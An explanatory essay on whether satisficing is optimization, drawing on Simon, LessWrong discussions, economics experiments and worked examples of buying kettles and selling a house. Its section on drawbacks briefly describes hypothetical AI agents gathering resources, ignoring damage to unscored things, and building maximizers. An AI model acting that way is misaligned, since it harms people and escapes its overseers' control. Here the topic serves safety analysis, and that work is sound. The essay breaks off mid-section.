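# Is Satisficing a Form of Optimization, and Can a Satisficer Be Built Without an Optimizer?

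## What satisficing and optimizing mean, and what is in dispute

To satisfice is to accept an option because it is good enough, whereas to optimize, in the everyday sense, is to look for the best one. A driver satisfices if she takes the first free parking space within five minutes' walk, and optimizes if she circles until she is sure there is no closer one. The word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organizations make decisions. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about the idea ever since. AI safety researchers later joined the debate, some in the hope that a machine that accepts "good enough" would be less dangerous than one that pursues a goal as far as it can.

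A satisficer is an agent or procedure that accepts an option once it meets a standard of "good enough", and a maximizer is one that picks the option with the highest score or expected utility. "Optimizer" has at least three meanings, and much of the dispute depends on which one a speaker has in mind.

### Simon's satisficer

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, wanted to replace "economic man", the decision-maker of standard economic theory, with one whose abilities a real organism could have. Economic man must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome and rank all the payoffs consistently. He must also know what each action will bring about, or at least every outcome it could have and the probability of each. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity, though he conceded that the unconscious might be better at them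 than introspection suggests.

Simon's main simplification was a payoff function with only two values, 1 for "satisfactory" and 0 for "unsatisfactory". Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price of 15,000 dollars or more as satisfactory. Simon called the boundary the "aspiration level", a term from psychology; the more general term is "threshold". The chooser looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If she considers actions one at a time, she takes the first that qualifies and stops looking.

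This method can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions, where sixteen moves (eight by each player) allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he examined fewer than 100. He also compared the method to linear programming, the mathematics of planning under linear constraints, where checking that a plan is feasible is a separate task from finding the best feasible plan. Requiring the payoff to exceed a fixed amount adds one more constraint to check.

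The same method works when payoffs have several components. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets all three. She doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Without such weights, maximizing is more than just difficult, because there is no single scale on which one job could rank highest. In a 1956 paper about a simple foraging organism, Simon named this behaviour satisficing and wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimize.

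Riccardo Volpato, in *Is 'satificing' optimisation?* (2020) on the forum LessWrong, raised the objection that satisficing is optimization once time and effort are counted. Simon had anticipated this objection. He wrote that if payoffs and search costs shared a common measure, one could compute the optimal degree of persistence, but that an organism generally doesn't know those costs. The later literature split along roughly this line. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) identifies two traditions. One studies problems with known outcomes and probabilities, where optimizing is the standard and satisficing usually falls short of it. The other studies problems that nobody can write down completely or solve in practice, where a simple threshold rule can beat more elaborate methods. So the objection has force when the chooser could state the whole problem, including search costs,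 and much less otherwise.

Philosophers draw a related distinction based on motive. In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) distinguishes two kinds of agent. One aims at the best option but settles for less because something else weighs against it. The other rejects the better option because the good-enough one already gets her what she really wants. Tucker uses "satisficing" only for the second. An observer can easily miss the difference because both agents end up with a less than optimal option.

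### Vaniver's formal satisficer and the comment of 2015

In AI safety, one version of the dispute comes from the comments under *Defining a limited satisficer*, a post that the researcher Stuart Armstrong published on LessWrong in March 2015. Armstrong used the word informally, for an agent that achieves its goal without making huge changes to the world. A commenter called Vaniver thought this a poor use of the term (where was the threshold?) and wrote down what a satisficer in the traditional sense consists of:

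- a score $u(x)$, which gives the desirability of any candidate solution $x$;
- a threshold $u_0$;
- a proposal sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$, the order in which candidates come up for consideration.

The procedure works through the sequence and returns the first $x_t$ for which $u(x_t) \ge u_0$. The score, the threshold and the proposal sequence together fully determine the result. The proposal sequence deserves more attention than it usually gets, because two satisficers with the same score and threshold can return different things if their sequences differ. Simon could not predict which of several winning moves a chess player would choose, because he had no theory of the order in which the player examines moves.

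Vaniver then loosened the definition to let the threshold depend on the candidates seen so far, the sequence contain randomness, and the next proposal depend on earlier scores. This last change means the procedure can use scores to move towards better candidates, whereas with a fixed order they only determine when it stops.

Vaniver's "well-behaved" satisficer considers candidates in rising order of effort and harm to others. To get the light in a room right, it would try the curtains early, a satellite that blocks the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never reach that option. Following this order strictly amounts to minimizing effort and harm subject to $u(x) > u_0$, which is again an optimization problem. Vaniver therefore asked only for a sequence that generally rises, to keep the ease of search that makes satisficing attractive.

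Another commenter in the thread listed the ways to model a satisficer that came to mind. Three of them suit an agent that knows something about the maximum of $u$:

- run a maximization algorithm and stop once it attains a threshold, say 90% of the maximum;
- run a probabilistic algorithm and stop once it has probably attained the threshold;
- set a threshold but keep searching while that stays cheap, with cost measured by, for example, the steps since the last improvement or the rate of improvement.

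For an agent that knows little about the maximum, the commenter added two more:

- run a maximization algorithm for $N$ steps and keep the best value found, or stop after a stretch without improvement;
- where search is expensive, accept the first solution that satisfies the constraints.

The commenter wrote that in all these models the satisficer is "basically carrying out some optimization algorithm with alternative stopping conditions", and inferred that such a satisficer "may exhibit some of the drawbacks one finds with optimizers". The commenter left open whether there is a model of a satisficer without an underlying optimizer.

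The diagnosis clearly fits the models that specify a maximization algorithm. It is less certain for the agent that accepts the first solution that satisfies the constraints, since that agent may just be going down a list, as in Vaniver's basic definition. Whether going down a list counts as an optimization algorithm depends on what "optimizer" means.

### Three senses of "optimizer"

**By mechanism.** *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap is. Vaniver's list-checker is a borderline case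 because it has candidates and an explicit score but does not use the scores to steer towards better candidates. The rest of the discussion needs a stricter reading that counts only systems that do. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, and they think it unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that, which bears on the 2015 inference.

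Economists can use "optimizing" to describe a person's choices, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace this sense to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 called a chooser rational if there is a single ranking by which she picks the top-ranked item from every menu. Milton Friedman later defended models in which people act "as if" they were solving a maximization problem, arguing that only the predictions matter. Artinger and colleagues point out that Simon wanted a model of the actual decision process.

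Samuelson's test is informative because a chooser can fail it. A diner who picks tea when the menu offers tea and coffee, but coffee when it also offers juice, fits no ranking of the drinks. But if the utility function can depend on anything, no chooser can fail. The web essay *Defining optimization* notes that for any series of choices, there is some utility function that those choices maximize. Hubinger and colleagues construct one by assigning 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Even a brick maximizes a function built this way. One answer to *Is 'satificing' optimisation?* says that satisficing is optimization, and so is any kind of decision process. That is true if it means only that some utility function fits the choices, but then we can't infer anything about drawbacks from it, because some utility function also fits what a brick does.

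Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization **by its effect** in the world. An optimizing system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, even if something disturbs it along the way. A building crew qualifies because it will rebuild a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A tree qualifies because it grows towards full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, although nothing inside it compares candidate trees. Flint also rejects the bottle cap, but for a different reason than Hubinger and colleagues do. His reason is that a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

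Something can optimize in either sense without optimizing in the other. The tree optimizes by effect without any search. A program that searches for the best plan optimizes by mechanism, even if nobody carries out the plan and the world stays unchanged. Flint's opening example, a short program that finds the square root of two by following the slope of an error function downhill, satisfies both definitions, and it recovers if someone overwrites its current guess. The program halts once the slope falls below $10^{-8}$, but hardly anyone would call it a satisficer, so a stopping rule is a poor way to tell satisficers from optimizers.

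### Selection strength

None of these definitions specifies how strongly a system selects. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure of this. If an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would occur with probability $p$ without optimization, the optimization power is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The same formula measures the selection strength of a procedure that keeps a fraction $p$ of the candidates. Keeping one in two takes 1 bit, and keeping one in 1,024 takes 10. *How to measure optimisation power* discusses the example of a one-in-a-million solution, which comes to 19.9 bits.

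The number applies directly to a satisficer. Suppose candidates arrive at random and a fraction $p$ of them reach the threshold. The first acceptable candidate is a random draw from that fraction, so the selection strength is $\log_2(1/p)$, and the satisficer examines $1/p$ candidates on average. Selection strength therefore depends on the threshold, and we can tell little about it from the label "satisficer" alone. A satisficer barely selects if half the candidates reach its threshold, but if only one in 1,024 does, it selects about as hard as a maximizer that keeps the best of a thousand candidates.

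Every such figure is relative to a base distribution, the probabilities with which candidates turn up before any selection by score. *How to measure optimisation power* describes the phrase "random tries" as too vague to specify this distribution, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes a default distribution in its set-up. The choice of distribution can change the figure a great deal. Yudkowsky observes that a solution obvious to any human looks probable against a human baseline but wildly improbable against random noise.

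### Four drawbacks

The 2015 comment did not list the drawbacks it had in mind, but four come up repeatedly in discussions of maximizers.

1. **Extreme solutions to a faulty proxy.** A score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and a procedure that pushes it to the limit tends to find options where the two have come apart.
2. **Damage to whatever is not scored.** An agent whose score counts only paperclips has no reason to prefer "make 10 paperclips" to "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans", the example in the thread under *Defining a limited satisficer*.
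3. **Gathering of resources.** Money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so an agent may collect far more of them than its task seems to call for, a worry that extends to satisficers in a 2021 post listed under LessWrong's *Satisficer* tag, "Satisficers Tend To Seek Power".
4. **Becoming or building a maximizer.** An agent able to rewrite itself or construct other agents may produce a maximizer, as Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers would want to do.

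One of these can change without the other. Lower selection strength should help with a faulty proxy, because the accepted option is closer to a typical candidate, but it may not reduce unscored damage. In the thread's geometric example, a score depends on only two of ten dimensions, so the other eight can vary freely without changing it, and accepting any value close to the maximum allows even more variation. A satisficer that doesn't distinguish between the two paperclip plans may take whichever its search finds first. The intuition that it would pick the gentle one assumes that doing harm takes effort, which may not be true for a capable machine.

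We therefore need to check the inference from "satisficers run optimization algorithms" to "satisficers share the drawbacks of optimizers" separately for each drawback. For every satisficer, from a shopper with a list to a trained neural network, we need to ask in which sense it optimizes and which of the four drawbacks it has.

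## A shopper who takes the first acceptable item on a list

A shopper works down a list of kettles and buys the first one that meets her standard. She compares each kettle with a threshold, never with another kettle. Economists can still describe her as a maximizer, using either an argument that works for almost any rule of choice or one that holds only under specific conditions.

### Scoring acceptable items 1 and the rest 0

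Let $S$ be the set of acceptable kettles, and let $1_S(x)$, the indicator function of $S$, equal 1 if kettle $x$ is in $S$ and 0 if it isn't. If the list contains an acceptable kettle, the highest value of $1_S$ on the list is 1, and the kettles that reach it are exactly the acceptable ones. So a shopper who picks an acceptable kettle picks one that maximizes $1_S$, and in this sense satisficing is maximizing.

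Simon's payoff function, with its two values for "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", already has this form. But the proof doesn't depend on how $S$ was chosen. The acceptable kettles could be those that score above a threshold, those with an odd serial number, or just the worst kettle in the shop. Any rule that sorts the options into acceptable and unacceptable and then picks an acceptable one maximizes the indicator function of its acceptable set. This includes the rule of insisting on the best kettle, where the acceptable set contains only the best.

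We also can't infer from the argument how a shopper chooses. A second shopper might inspect every kettle in town and draw lots among the acceptable ones, and a third might send her sister, but all three would maximize the same function. Nor can we predict which acceptable kettle each will bring home, since every acceptable kettle scores 1.

An optimizer by mechanism would get little help from this function, because every unacceptable kettle scores 0, even a near miss, so the scores don't show where to look next. If it has only the scores to use, it can only try one kettle after another until one scores 1, as the shopper does.

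"Accept what is good enough" and "maximize the indicator function $1_S$" describe the same agent only if the shopper can tell whether a kettle is acceptable. Suppose she knows only the probability that each kettle will last five years. A satisficer might buy the first one with a 95% chance. A maximizer of the expected value of $1_S$ would buy the kettle with the highest chance, so she would pass over the first one if another had a 99% chance.

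### A ranking that depends on the list

The second argument gives a single ranking that predicts the shopper's choice from every menu. It requires that her threshold is fixed and that kettles always come up in the same order, so that a shorter menu is the full list with some items missing. We also assume that she takes the last item if none is acceptable.

The ranking puts all acceptable items at the top, in list order, and all unacceptable items below them, in reverse list order. If a menu contains an acceptable item, she takes the first one, which is the highest-ranked item on the menu. If it contains none, she takes the last item, which is again the highest-ranked. So she behaves on every menu as if she were maximizing this ranking.

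For example, suppose kettles $a$, $b$ and $c$ score 5, 8 and 9, and the shopper's threshold is 7. The table shows which kettle she takes when the list runs from $a$ to $c$ and when it is reversed.

| Menu | List order $a, b, c$ | List order $c, b, a$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| $a$ and $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| $b$ and $c$ | $b$ | $c$ |
| all three | $b$ | $c$ |

With the first order, she chooses as if she ranked $b$ over $c$ over $a$, although $c$ has the highest score. With the second, she chooses as if she ranked $c$ over $b$ over $a$, so no single ranking fits both columns. Since her standard and the kettles are the same in both cases, the ranking of $b$ against $c$ comes from the order of the list rather than her taste.

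Unlike the indicator-function argument, this result could have turned out false. Three items give four menus with a real choice, and there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ ways to pick one item from each. Only six of the 24 fit a ranking. The shopper's choices always fit one if the order of the list is fixed, but a small change to the shop can prevent this. Suppose a website sorts its results from $a$ to $c$ when there are three or more, and from $c$ to $a$ when there are fewer. If she accepts $b$ and $c$ but not $a$, she takes $b$ from all three but $c$ when offered only $b$ and $c$. Like the diner's switch from tea to coffee, these choices fit no ranking.

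In the second column of the table, the satisficer chooses exactly as a maximizer of the score would, which makes it hard to infer the mechanism from her choices. An observer who saw only her purchases would probably conclude that she compares all the kettles and takes the best.

So the shopper optimizes by description if the order of the list is fixed. Like Vaniver's list-checker, she doesn't optimize by mechanism in the strict sense. Her rule doesn't cover what she does if someone takes the kettle out of her trolley, so it's unclear whether she optimizes by effect.

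Whether the shopper shares the drawbacks of an optimizer depends more on the list than on this ranking. Suppose the score is a customer rating and a few sellers have bought fake reviews. A maximizer picks the kettle with the highest rating, which may well be fake. The shopper takes the first kettle rated above her threshold. Its rating is probably honest if most of the ratings above the threshold are, though a very high threshold may leave mainly fakes. Her rule doesn't protect against damage that the score leaves out. If the rating ignores pollution, the order of the list decides whether she buys a kettle from a polluting factory, so whoever arranges the list has a lot of power over the result. But nothing in her rule leads her to gather money, lengthen the list or hire a better shopper. She would do these things only if they were on the list, met the threshold and came before anything else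 that did. It is safe to assume this won't happen with a list of kettles, but less safe with a machine whose list contains every plan it can think of.

### Watching the search

If the order can vary freely from menu to menu, final choices can't refute the satisficing model. If every item is acceptable, the shopper takes whatever comes first, so we can explain any choice from any menu by assuming that the item she took came first.

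To test the model, experimenters therefore need data on the search. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions that apply when we know which items a shopper looked at and in what order. She should choose the last item she looked at, unless she looked at all of them. The value of the best item she has seen so far should also predict whether she keeps looking.

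In an earlier experiment, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found that most of their subjects searched one item at a time and stopped once they reached a satisfactory level. The subjects, students at New York University, chose among amounts of money, each written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen offered 10, 20 or 40 of these sums. Working out a sum takes effort, but the largest amount is clearly the best option, so the experimenters could identify every failure to find it.

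In the ordinary version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They failed to choose the best option almost 38% of the time, and on average they earned $3.12 less per round than they could have, a loss of 17%. When there were 40 options, each with seven operations, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

These figures don't show why the students missed the best option. So in the main version, with 76 students and 1,066 rounds, Caplin and colleagues also recorded provisional choices. A student could change her selection at any time during the two-minute round. Her payment depended on what she had selected at one random moment, which she learned only after the round ended. This gave her a reason to always keep the best option she had found so far selected, so her sequence of selections shows how her choice developed.

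If people evaluate options one at a time and remember the best, each new selection should be worth more than the last. For almost 70% of the students, more than nine in ten switches were to a more valuable option. The researchers compared the students with simulated ones who switched at random, and classified 68 of the 76 as sequential searchers because they fitted the pattern well enough. They estimated the value at which these 68 stopped searching, assuming that everyone facing the same kind of screen had the same threshold, with some random variation.

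| Options on the screen | Threshold with three operations (dollars) | Threshold with seven operations (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.54 | 6.36 |
| 20 | 11.18 | 9.95 |
| 40 | 15.54 | 10.84 |

These thresholds correctly classify about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue for the simpler sums and about 78% for the harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that satisficing describes the group, but individuals varied a lot, and for six of the 68 students the thresholds did worse than guessing.

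The researchers also used the record of provisional choices to test other explanations. Students who found a high value with their first selection stopped early, and those who switched most often took much longer. If they had searched for a fixed time and kept the best option found, they would have stopped at about the same time whatever they had found. The researchers then fitted a model in which students looked at every option but made mistakes in their sums. It predicted that students would miss the best of 40 hard options 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. It also predicted more switches to worse options than students actually made.

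A third possibility is that the threshold came from an optimal calculation of search costs. In the researchers' model of such a calculation, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of options, and it falls during a round because later selections are less likely to count. The students' thresholds rose with the number of options, and the researchers found no evidence that the thresholds fell during a round. This suggests that the students used a rule of thumb, as Simon had proposed, although it is evidence against only this model of search costs.

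About half of the students (53%) searched mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and these students did worse when the best option was further down. In a smaller experiment with 21 students and sums of varying difficulty, people also tended to try easy sums before hard ones. That resembles part of Vaniver's "well-behaved" satisficer, which considers candidates in rising order of effort. The students did slightly more than the shopper, since they compared each new amount with the best so far. But the position and difficulty of the sums clearly influenced where they looked, even though the instructions described both as unrelated to the sums' value.

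### Judging an option by its own costs

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) try to define "good enough" without a threshold in *Satisficing Equilibria*. They object that Simon's aspiration levels are arbitrary. If the level is too low, the chooser gives up quality needlessly, and if it is too high, nothing qualifies. They argue that it is hard to set a good level without first finding the best option, which satisficing was supposed to avoid. If they are right, a sensible satisficer needs an optimizer to set its threshold. The students in the experiment are some evidence against this, because they applied workable thresholds to screens whose best option they often never found. However, they knew the distribution the amounts came from.

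Stirling and colleagues replace the threshold with a comparison inside each option. An option satisfices if its benefits at least make up for its costs. A further condition removes any option for which there is an alternative that gives more benefit at no extra cost, or the same benefit for less. To put benefits and costs in comparable units, the theory expresses both as shares. The "selectability" $p_S(u)$ is option $u$'s share of the total benefit, and the "rejectability" $p_R(u)$ is its share of the total cost, so each adds up to 1 over all the options. An option passes the first test if

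$$p_S(u) \ge b \, p_R(u),$$

where $b$ expresses how much the chooser cares about saving resources. Here is an example with four kettles and $b = 1$.

| Kettle | Share of benefit | Share of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 0.40 | 0.30 | stays |
| Steel | 0.30 | 0.15 | stays |
| Plastic | 0.20 | 0.20 | passes the first test, but steel gives more for less |
| Copper | 0.10 | 0.35 | fails the first test |

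Stirling and colleagues set out to avoid optimization, but their derivation contains a maximization. They define the satisficing options as the largest set $A$ that maximizes the sum of $p_S(u) - b\,p_R(u)$ over its members. Applying this definition literally would mean comparing all 16 subsets of the four kettles. But a set reaches the maximum if it includes every kettle for which the difference is positive and none for which it is negative, so four yes-or-no checks are enough. They add in a note that this is the only sense in which their satisficing involves a "best". As with the indicator function, one can write the rule as a maximization, but following it doesn't require searching for a maximum.

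The claim that each option is judged on its own merits is harder to defend, because an option's shares of benefit and cost depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose the figures in the table come from raw benefits of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and raw costs of 30, 15, 20 and 35, and the shop stops selling the plastic and copper kettles. The glass kettle now has 57% of the benefit and 67% of the cost, so it fails, although the kettle itself has not changed. A shopper who takes the most beneficial kettle that passes both tests will buy glass from the menu of four but steel from the menu of two. No single ranking fits both choices, even though this satisficer's definition contains an explicit maximization. The choices of the simple shopper with a fixed list do fit a single ranking.

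Using shares causes another problem. The benefit and cost columns each add up to 1, so at least one option must have a benefit share at least as large as its cost share, and that option always passes when $b \le 1$. If a shop sells only one kettle, that kettle has 100% of the benefit and 100% of the cost, so it passes at any price. Stirling and colleagues write that "there are no bad choices" among the options that pass their tests, but that doesn't follow if the shares come from rescaling raw figures in this way.

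The theory does not fully describe a mechanism. It defines which options qualify but leaves the choice among them to the chooser's "disposition". She must also know all the options before she can compute the shares, whereas the shopper with a list can buy the second kettle without knowing that a third exists. Still, a program could apply both tests without using scores to steer towards better candidates, so the theory does not need an optimizer by mechanism.

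### Maximizing as one selection rule among many

Ordinary game theory assumes that players choose the options with the highest payoff. Mathematicians write this operation as "argmax", a function that takes a scoring of the options and returns those that score highest. Nardo (2023), in *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, treats argmax as one of many selection rules, where a selection rule can be any function that takes a scoring and returns a set of options the agent might choose. One such rule returns the lowest-scoring options, which is useful for modelling an adversary.

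Nardo's satisficer has an "anchor point", a fixed option $s$ such as the default, and may choose any option that scores at least as high:

$$\{x : u(x) \ge u(s)\}.$$

With the three kettles from before and $b$ as the anchor, the rule returns $b$ and $c$. The threshold is now the score of an available option, so the set can't be empty. This avoids half of Stirling and colleagues' objection to aspiration levels. The shopper can also set the threshold without knowing the best score.

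Nardo calls every selection rule an "optimiser", so the satisficer counts as one by definition. A rule that ignores the scores and always returns the same kettle also counts as one, so we can't tell from the label whether a rule has the four drawbacks.

The formalism specifies a rule but not how the shopper carries it out. Her taking $a$ would refute the model, but the model doesn't predict whether she takes $b$ or $c$, because it doesn't include the order of the list. One program could implement the rule by going down the list, and another by finding the maximum, then picking at random from everything that scores at least as high as the anchor. In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*, Nardo makes a similar point about why players choose optimally. An economist might appeal to the players' rationality and knowledge, an evolutionary biologist to natural selection, and a machine-learning engineer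 to the process that trained the players.

The second part also combines selection rules. If each player in a game has a rule, the group has one too, which returns the combinations of choices in which every player's choice is acceptable to that player, given what the others do. Combining two maximizers this way doesn't always produce a maximizer. In one of Nardo's examples, two children each have a cookie. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's, and if only Tommy is awake, he gets them both into trouble. If both sleep or both are awake, each keeps one cookie. The combined rule accepts both being awake, because neither child would gain by going to sleep, but rejects both being asleep, because Angelica would gain by waking up. The payoffs are the same in these two situations, so a rule based only on payoffs couldn't accept one and reject the other.

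Nardo notes that one can always avoid this by counting the choice itself as part of the outcome. In the same way, we could keep a ranking for the shopper whose list someone reversed by treating "$b$ ahead of $c$" and "$b$ behind $c$" as different items. But with enough relabelling, any behaviour fits some ranking.

A combined rule may also return the empty set. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have done better to show the other side, so no combination is acceptable to both maximizers. Two people playing the game would still each show a coin, but the rule doesn't indicate how they would choose a side.

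## A house seller who accepts a good-enough offer

Unlike the kettle shopper, who can look at one more kettle for almost nothing, a house seller who turns down an offer keeps paying interest, insurance and heating until the next one arrives. A good-enough price today may therefore leave her better off than a higher one months later. Her case is a good test of the claim that satisficing is optimization once we count the cost of searching.

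### The best price to hold out for

In Simon's model, the seller sets an acceptance price each day. If any offers exceed it, he takes the highest, and otherwise he keeps the house for another day. So he satisfices from one day to the next but maximizes among the offers of a single day. The model helped Simon answer the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if he finds both very satisfactory. The seller may never face that choice, because he may have to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next.

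Simon left open in a 1953 memorandum how a rational seller would set the acceptance price, then gave the answer in an appendix to the 1955 paper. The best acceptance price for today equals what the seller can expect to get if he doesn't sell today and sets the best prices from tomorrow on. If he set it lower, he would sometimes accept offers worth less than waiting, and if he set it higher, he would sometimes refuse offers worth more. Simon calculated the price by assuming a final day on which the house is certain to sell and working backwards.

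Suppose a seller will get four offers, one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting is free. If she rejects the first three, she has to take the fourth, which will be $250,000 on average, so she should accept the third if it is at least $250,000. With this rule, she can expect $262,500 on average if she rejects the first two, so she should accept the second if it is at least that much. By the same reasoning, her threshold for the first is about $269,500.

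The calculation is even simpler without a deadline. Let $X$ be the next offer and $c$ the cost of waiting for it. After each refusal the seller is back where she started, so her best threshold $r$, which economists call the reservation price, never changes. By Simon's result, $r$ equals the value of waiting. If she waits, she pays $c$, sees the next offer, and either takes it or carries on, which is again worth $r$:

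$$r = E[\max(X, r)] - c.$$

Subtracting $r$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$c = E[\max(X - r, 0)].$$

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds $r$, counting an offer below $r$ as zero improvement. At the best threshold, this expected improvement equals the cost of waiting one more round.

With offers spread evenly between $200,000 and $300,000, the chance that the next one beats $r$ is $(300{,}000 - r)/100{,}000$, and it then beats $r$ by $(300{,}000 - r)/2$ on average. So

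$$c = \frac{(300{,}000 - r)^2}{200{,}000}.$$

If waiting for each offer costs $2,000, $r$ is $280,000. One offer in five is at least that high, so the seller sees five offers on average. If the wait costs $8,000, $r$ falls to $260,000, and she sees two and a half on average.

The table shows what a seller can expect to keep after paying for every offer she waits for, including the first.

| Threshold | Waiting costs $2,000 per offer | Waiting costs $8,000 per offer |
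|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $271,000 | $259,000 |
| $260,000 | $275,000 | $260,000 |
| $270,000 | $278,333 | $258,333 |
| $280,000 | $280,000 | $250,000 |
| $290,000 | $275,000 | $215,000 |

A satisficer who always holds out for at least $280,000 does as well as the optimizer in the first market. In the second she ends up $10,000 worse off than the optimizer, because she sells for $290,000 on average but spends $40,000 on waiting. So a satisficer with a fixed threshold behaves optimally only if the threshold happens to suit the market.

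Whoever works out $r$ solves an optimization problem, but finishes before the first offer arrives. The seller then compares each offer with $r$, which doesn't require an optimizer. She would do the same if her brother had given her the number.

### Two reasons for stopping at the same price

In the economist George Stigler's influential 1961 theory of search, a used-car buyer keeps searching until the cost of searching further equals the gain from it. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) said that Stigler had poured the idea of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Simon had shown with his house seller that search can be treated as utility maximization, but he thought this unnecessary, since a chooser can also satisfice.

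David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that satisficing and optimizing are different rules even when they lead to the same choice. His satisficer stops searching because the best option so far is good enough, while his "subtle" optimizer stops because the probability of finding something better, multiplied by the utility of finding it, has fallen below the cost of looking. If we read that utility as the gain over the offer in hand, this is the rule behind the formula for $r$. An optimizing seller must know the distribution of offers and the cost of waiting, whereas a satisficing seller needs only her threshold and the current offer.

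We can tell an optimizer from a satisficer by changing the cost of waiting during the sale. Suppose both sellers hold out for $280,000 while waiting costs $2,000 per offer, and then both buy a new home, which raises the cost to $8,000. The optimizer lowers her threshold to $260,000 and accepts the next offer, which is $265,000. The satisficer refuses it, unless she has some other reason to revise what counts as good enough.

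Schmidtz thinks that satisficing can be rational. He distinguishes between making one part of life go as well as possible and making life as a whole go well. Someone who spends every weekend looking for a slightly better house has less time for her children and her work, so a person who is optimizing her life as a whole will often satisfice about houses. But Schmidtz objects to calling this satisficing a subtle kind of optimizing, because that attributes calculations to people that they often don't perform and couldn't perform with the information they have.

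He suspects that satisficing makes most sense for people who know exactly what they want. His example is Jay Rosenberg, who listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first house that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, so he bought it and stayed there. Someone with only a vague idea of what she wants is usually better off searching for a set time and taking what she likes best.

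### The cost of working out when to stop

The formula gives the best threshold if the seller already knows the cost of waiting and the distribution of offers. If she doesn't, she can study past sales or pay for a valuation, but then she has to decide how much research to do. Finding the best amount takes further work, and she has to decide how much of that to do, and so on without end. This regress threatens the idea that a satisficer is optimizing once we count all the money, time and effort she spends, because that includes the effort of thinking.

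Suppose the seller doesn't know whether waiting will cost $2,000 or $8,000 per offer. If she sets her threshold at $270,000, she loses only $1,667 compared with the best threshold, whichever cost is right. So she shouldn't pay more than $1,667 to find out. But to know this, she has to work out what various thresholds would earn her at each cost, and it would be odd to do all that just to decide whether to find out which cost is right.

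Schmidtz makes the point with a shopper choosing toothpaste. She could try to work out exactly when searching for a better brand stops being worthwhile, but that may take more effort than toothpaste deserves. Someone might reply that she only needs a rough answer. Schmidtz responds that this is his point, since a person who settles for a roughly right stopping point is satisficing about when to stop.

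*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives a version of this for computer programs that look for a short route through a network of positions. Users care about both the length of the route and the computing time, so the best solution depends on both. A program must examine every position on the route it returns. If it examines any others, a program that went straight along the same route would have done better by taking less time. But a program that examines only the positions on its route can't know that there was no shorter one. So no program can guarantee the best combination of route and computing time, because the time spent checking would make the solution worse.

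This argument rules out a guarantee, but a seller can still do as well as possible on average, which is what Hansson and Mayer recommend and what the reservation price achieves. A seller who accepts $280,000 may miss an offer of $299,000 the next day, but with the right information she can know that no other threshold would do better on average.

*We Are Optimizers* defends optimizing against the regress. It first argues that satisficers face the same problem, because a satisfactory choice presupposes a satisfactory set of options, which someone also has to choose. In practice, people end the regress by taking something for granted without deliberation. This is true, but it is a bigger problem for the optimizer. A satisficer can take her threshold from habit or from a neighbour and still be a satisficer, whereas an optimizer who picks her stopping point this way can no longer claim that it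 is the best one.

The paper's second argument is that when one could always improve a decision by thinking a little longer, stopping anywhere is optimal because there is no last step. Schmidtz discusses such a case, taken from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that, whenever he plans to drink it, he would do better to wait another day. No day is optimal, but some days are better than others, since the wine is much better after a year than after a week. Schmidtz concludes only that picking some day is better than never drinking the wine.

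*We Are Optimizers* ends up with a modest kind of optimizer, who settles for good-enough limits on the search and then picks the best option within them. A seller who waits a month and takes the highest offer still open fits this description, but one who takes the first offer above $280,000 fits it only if she also judges that waiting longer wouldn't be worthwhile.

### Setting a price without knowing the odds

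Simon's seller can set the best acceptance price only if he has "virtually complete information" about the offers he can expect in every later period. Simon thought a seller without it would start with quite a high price, watch what people offer, and gradually adjust his price until he gets an offer he accepts, without ever calculating a probability.

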